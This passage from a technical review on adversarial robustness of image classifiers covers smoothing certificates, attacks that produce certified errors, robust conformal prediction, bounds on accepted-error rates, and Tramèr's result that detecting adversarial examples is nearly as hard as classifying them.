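An attacker can get around the certificate in two ways. First, the certificate covers only random draws of six fixed changes, so it does not limit what a change chosen by PGD can do to a certified image. Second, its probability assumes that nobody selected the image for its response. The very confident errors that PGD produces have large margins, so the rule would certify many of them. The attacker could also search for an image with both a large margin and a large displacement. The calibration images suggest that this combination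 is rare but do not rule it out. Kalita and Singh report testing the certificate only on clean and corrupted images. It certified at most 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and none of those flipped.

### Certified errors

A prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests with the ResNet-50, smoothing certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% of all images were both certified and correct. Even without an attack, one in five certified predictions was wrong, as were three in ten for the vision transformer at a radius of 0.25. A gate that accepted every certified prediction would accept these errors.

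An attacker can also produce such errors deliberately. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, developed the Shadow Attack, which looks for an altered image that smoothing both misclassifies and certifies at a large radius. For a wrong class $\bar{y}$, it maximises

$$-L(x+\delta, \bar{y}) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

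Here $L$ is the average loss over several hundred noisy copies, so minimising it makes the classifier assign nearly all of them to the wrong class. The other terms keep the change hard to notice: $C$ penalises shifts in overall colour, $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ penalises differences between the red, green and blue changes. The resulting change is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that can have a large L2 norm and still look natural.

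The less restricted version of the attack found a misclassified image for every image that the smoothed classifier labeled. The table compares average certified radii.

| Noise $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

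On CIFAR-10, the misclassified attack images had larger radii than the natural images at every noise level, so a gate that accepted images with large radii would have favored the attack images. Ghiasi and colleagues say the attack images had larger radii on average throughout, but their ImageNet figures show the opposite at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, and a full search might have found larger radii.

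The bound still holds in these cases. A radius of 0.65 guarantees that every image within that distance of the received one gets the same label, even though that label is wrong. The original image lies outside that region. If it has its own certificate with a different label, the two regions cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least the sum of the two radii. For typical CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.5$, that sum is about 1.1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, which is common in attacks, allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, so an attacker can move an image past the certified regions.

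*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certificates cannot distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because both can have them. It also shows that certificates help attackers. An attack that used them found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Hiding the radius from users would give little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can use it to compute the radius.

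## Guarantees about errors among accepted predictions

Because a certificate can cover a wrong prediction as easily as a right one, a limit on how far scores can move does not limit how many accepted predictions are wrong. For that, the user needs a limit on the accepted-error rate while an attack is under way:

$$\text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all predictions accepted}}$$

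An attacker can raise the error rate among accepted predictions by getting errors accepted or by getting correct predictions rejected, which shrinks the denominator. A guarantee has to limit both, and it requires some information about which predictions are correct.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction gets that information from labelled calibration images. It outputs a set of labels for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Each candidate label gets a nonconformity score, for example one minus its softmax probability, so a high score means a poor fit. Suppose the true labels of nine calibration images have these scores:

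0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.41, 0.63, 0.90

With $n$ images and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here that is the ninth score, 0.90. A new image with class probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 has scores of 0.30, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.99, so its set contains the first two labels.

As with the no-flip certificate, exchangeability makes the score of the new image's true label equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the score exceeds the threshold at most one time in ten. This holds regardless of the model's accuracy, though a poor model produces larger sets.

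The step about ranks fails under attack because the attacker chooses a perturbation that raises the true label's score, so that score ranks highest far more than one time in ten. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), attacks on ordinary conformal sets for CIFAR-10 soon reduced the share that contained the true label to nearly zero, even at very small budgets. The conformal literature calls this share "coverage", but "set coverage" is clearer because a gate's coverage is the share of inputs it accepts.

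### Widening the threshold

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for attacks within a stated L2 budget $\epsilon$. Gendler and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, set out its steps:

1. Replace each label's score with its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Convert the averages with $\Phi^{-1}$. By the smoothing bound, an attack can then move any converted score by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$.
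3. Find the threshold $\tau$ on clean calibration images as usual, and add $\epsilon/\sigma$ to it.

If the true label scores below $\tau$ on the clean image, it still scores below $\tau + \epsilon/\sigma$ after the attack. At least 90% of images satisfy the first bound, so at least 90% also satisfy the second.

Suppose the scores in the example are already averages over noise and $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$. The threshold of 0.90 converts to 1.28, the allowance raises it to 1.78, and converting back gives 0.963. The third label, with a score of 0.96, now enters the set. At a budget of $2\sigma$, the threshold rises to 0.9995 and the set contains all four labels.

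Here the attacker may alter an image but may not choose which one. Someone who submits only photographs the model is known to misclassify breaks exchangeability without altering any of them. The calibration images must also be clean. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method by Scholten and Günnemann that relaxes this kind of assumption by combining models trained on separate parts of the data. The method protects against both altered test images and poisoned training data.

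### Sampling error and the size of the sets

In practice, the average in step 1 has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues did not account for the error in this estimate, so their guarantee is invalid. Bounding the error separately for every calibration image is a poor remedy. Yan and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence for each, the probability that all the bounds hold together would be only 0.0045%.

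They use the sampled average itself as the score instead. Calibration and test scores then come from the same procedure and remain exchangeable, so only the step from the clean test image to the attacked one needs an allowance for sampling error. With $N$ noisy copies and a failure probability of $\beta$ for each use of the bound, the allowance and the new threshold are

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}, \qquad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau + b) + \epsilon/\sigma\big) + b$$

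where $\tau$ is now on the original scale from 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, which gives $b = 0.116$. A threshold of 0.90 then exceeds 1 before any allowance for the attack, so every label enters the set. The corrected method did return every label for every image in their tests.

To get smaller sets, they replaced each score with its rank among held-out scores, then applied a steep S-shaped function. This leaves few scores near the threshold, so loosening the threshold admits fewer extra labels. The table gives average set sizes for 90% set coverage at $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$.

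| Dataset | L2 budget | Corrected method | With reshaped scores | Further change used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.3 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 100 | 18.3 | Retrained network |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1,000 | 59.1 | Tighter bound on sampling error |

Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 sets to 1.8 labels. A set of 59 labels is of little use for an automatic decision, even though the guarantee holds.

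Zargarbashi and Bojchevski need fewer noisy copies because they compute the share of copies on which a label's score reaches a fixed level, instead of averaging. Here, a high score means the label fits well. Calibration sets the level so that, for 90% of images, the true label reaches it on at least 60% of the copies. To allow for an attack, they lower the required share, from 60% to 40% at $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, before a correction for sampling error. The same calculation applies to every image, and about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10.

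RCP1, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) introduced in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, uses a single noisy copy of each image. It calibrates for higher set coverage than the user needs. At $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, it targets 96.3% coverage on clean images so that no attack can push average coverage below 90%. Its sets are about as large as those from the counting method with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 1,000 ImageNet images with a large vision transformer took 33 seconds, compared with an estimated 71 minutes for 128 copies. However, its results are more random, so the same image can get a small set on one run and a large one on the next. The noise also has to be fresh, because an attacker who knew it in advance could break the guarantee.

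Other methods do not use noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses programs that compute limits on a network's output, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. Both need one run per image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues note that these methods' results cover budgets about a tenth as large.

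### Why set coverage does not limit accepted errors

A gate could accept a prediction whenever its conformal set contains exactly one label. Suppose it processes 1,000 attacked images with a robust guarantee of 90%, and the results are as follows:

| | One label (accepted) | Several labels (sent to a person) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true label | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Set misses the true label | 100 | 0 | 100 |
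| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The coverage guarantee limits misses to a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, so if the gate accepts a share $a$, up to $\alpha/a$ of the accepted predictions can be wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 20% for a gate that accepts half the inputs and 50% for one that accepts a fifth, even when set coverage is exactly 90%. If the gate accepts 10% or less, every accepted prediction could be wrong.

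In practice, misses may be spread more evenly between small and large sets. In one test of RCP1, sets with at most five labels contained the true label more often than the target rate. But the theorem does not guarantee this, and an attacker has a reason to concentrate misses in small sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes conformal sets as large as possible. If an attacker used it only on correctly classified images, it would remove correct predictions from the accepted group without lowering set coverage.

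### Bounding errors and acceptances together

A direct approach uses labelled data to choose a gate threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a set limit. *SIFT* (2026), a study of whether language models' written reasoning is faithful, proves such a bound, but only as the amount of calibration data goes to infinity. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also targets the risk among accepted cases.

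*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) stresses that a risk bound also needs a bound on how often the system acts. Without one, a system could meet any error limit by accepting almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, provide both bounds for a finite amount of data. They estimate the two rates from calibration cases, so the certificate applies to inputs like those cases. An attacker who alters later inputs can change both rates.

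*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network to minimise the error rate among accepted predictions under attack, at a target acceptance rate. Training against attacks can improve the network, but it does not prove that a stronger attack would fail.

The ProxC certificate covers attacks, but its 5% limit on changed predictions is a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that it approved 56.1% of images. If the approval rate stays the same under attack, up to 8.9% of approved predictions could be changed without exceeding the limit. The limit also applies to changed predictions rather than wrong ones. Only 48.5% of images were both approved and correct, so 13.5% of approved predictions were errors. The rate of changed predictions can also be higher for a rare class.

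The closest published result to a certified gate comes from Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*. Their classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and records "uncertain" for any copy whose entropy exceeds a threshold. The most common result, which can be "uncertain", becomes the output. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that confidently get the winning label, $p_B$ the share for the next label and $p_u$ the share marked "uncertain". Two radii follow from the smoothing bound:

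$$R_{CC} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\max\{p_B, p_u\})\big]$$

$$R_{NCL} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A + p_u) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

Within $R_{CC}$, the output keeps its label and stays confident. Within $R_{NCL}$, it may change to "uncertain" but not to a different confident label. With shares of 70%, 10% and 20% and $\sigma = 0.5$, $R_{CC}$ is 0.34 and $R_{NCL}$ is 0.64. An attacker might therefore get the prediction rejected with an L2 change of 0.4, but could not replace it with an accepted error.

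The two radii, measured on labelled images, together give an upper limit on the accepted-error rate. The table uses Däubener and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with $\sigma = 0.25$. The last two columns are calculated here from those results.

| L2 budget | Stays correct and accepted | Cannot become an accepted error | Highest accepted-error rate with the gate | Highest error rate with no gate |
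|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.3% | 70.0% | 30.5% | 30.3% |
| 0.4 | 58.9% | 60.9% | 39.9% | 39.8% |
| 0.8 | 37.9% | 38.2% | 62.0% | 61.8% |

At a budget of 0.4, up to 39.1% of images could become accepted errors, while at least 58.9% stay correct and accepted. The error rate among accepted predictions is therefore at most $39.1/(39.1+58.9)$, or 39.9%. These limits apply to the test images, and a claim about future images needs a further margin for the size of the test set.

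The gate does not improve the proven limit, partly because Däubener and colleagues set the entropy threshold to lose at most 1% of accuracy on clean validation images, so the gate rejects few predictions. A stricter threshold would block more errors but would also make it easier for an attacker to get correct predictions rejected.

### Certificates for calibration and unfamiliar inputs

The certified Brier score from *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* can also bound the share of accepted errors. If a gate requires a confidence of at least $t$, every accepted error adds at least $t^2$ to the sum of squared gaps between confidence and correctness, so a certified average of $B$ means that accepted errors make up at most $B/t^2$ of the images. For $B = 0.08$ and $t = 0.9$, that is 9.9%. If at least half the images are guaranteed to stay accepted, at most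 20% of accepted predictions are wrong.

However, the theorem applies only to images whose predicted labels have a certificate, so an attacker can change only the confidence of a prediction, not whether it is correct. The theorem therefore covers attacks that raise the confidence of an existing error but doesn't cover attacks that create a new error.

Unfamiliar inputs are a simpler case because every label is wrong for them, so a ceiling on confidence directly prevents an accepted error. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) study how to detect such inputs under attack. Suppose a certificate proves that no attack within the budget can raise an unfamiliar image's confidence above 0.7. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 will then reject that image under any such attack.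 If this holds for 95 of 100 unfamiliar test images, an attacker can get at most five of them accepted. Comparing the ceilings with the confidence of clean, familiar images also gives a guaranteed minimum AUROC for separating the two groups. These guarantees don't limit errors on familiar images, such as a diseased lung that the network classifies as normal with high confidence.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

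Many detectors have no proof but report very good results. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides a way to check whether such results are plausible. He counts a detector as robust on an image if it accepts the clean image with the right label and, for every change up to $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects. He then turns the detector into a classifier that never rejects:

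1. Run the detector on the received image. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search will succeed, because the clean original is within $\epsilon/2$ of the received image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the received image, so it is within $\epsilon$ of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct. A detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. The search is far too slow to run on a neural network, but the classifier needs no additional training data.

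Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. He used each detector's rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors to calculate the robust accuracy it implied. For example, a detector with 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors has a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares some of these figures with the accuracy of the robust classifiers he used as a benchmark.

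| Detector | Test | Claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Classifier's accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues' combined check | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

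Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any then known. Either the detectors' designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their attacks were too weak. Most had not tested an adaptive attack, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. Passing this check does not prove that a detector is robust. The log-odds test passed, but an adaptive attack still reduced its detection rate to zero.

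Useful detectors are still possible under this result, because a detector may withstand changes twice as large as a comparable classifier can. A slow classifier might also be easier to make robust than a fast one, although Tramèr doubts this because the main obstacle to robustness seems to be a shortage of data. The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover stickers or patches measured by their area.

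The most important detail for a gate is that Tramèr counts every rejected clean image as an error. A strict gate that accepts 40% of clean images, classifies them all correctly, and never accepts a misclassified attacked image would have a robust accuracy of 40%, which implies nothing surprising about classifiers at common perturbation budgets. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt a gate that keeps its accepted-error rate low by rejecting most inputs.

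### When stability does imply correctness

Tramèr also proved the converse, using a stability check as the detector. The detector accepts a prediction only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input. Suppose the classifier is right on every image within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean original, and an attacker moves the original by up to $\epsilon$ to an image that the detector accepts. The midpoint between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier's label for it is both the accepted label and the correct one. The accepted prediction is therefore right.

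Stability guarantees correctness here only because the classifier was already right throughout a region around the original image. A user can measure how often this condition holds on labelled images but cannot check it for a new image. The available certificates roughly match the prediction that a classifier allowed to reject inputs can tolerate twice the perturbation at the same robust accuracy. Tramèr cites a certified detector with 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a certified classifier with 39% at 4/255.

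The same argument gives a slightly better gate for the network in Däubener and colleagues' test, if the gate accepts only predictions with a smoothing certificate radius of at least 0.2 and the attacker's budget is 0.4. The network was correct with a radius of at least 0.2 on 69.7% of images, so at most 30.3% can become accepted errors. An attack can reduce the radius by at most 0.4, so the correct predictions with a radius of at least 0.6, which cover 49.1% of images, stay accepted. Ignoring sampling error, the accepted-error rate is at most $30.3/(30.3+49.1)$, or 38.2%, compared with 39.8% with no gate.

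Doubling both numbers gives a required radius of 0.4 and a budget of 0.8. The share of images that can become accepted errors is then 39.8%, compared with 61.8% with no gate. But a correct prediction is guaranteed to stay accepted only if its original radius is at least 1.2, and 100,000 noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.25$ cannot certify a radius above about 0.95. The attacker might therefore get every correct prediction rejected, leaving only errors among the accepted predictions.
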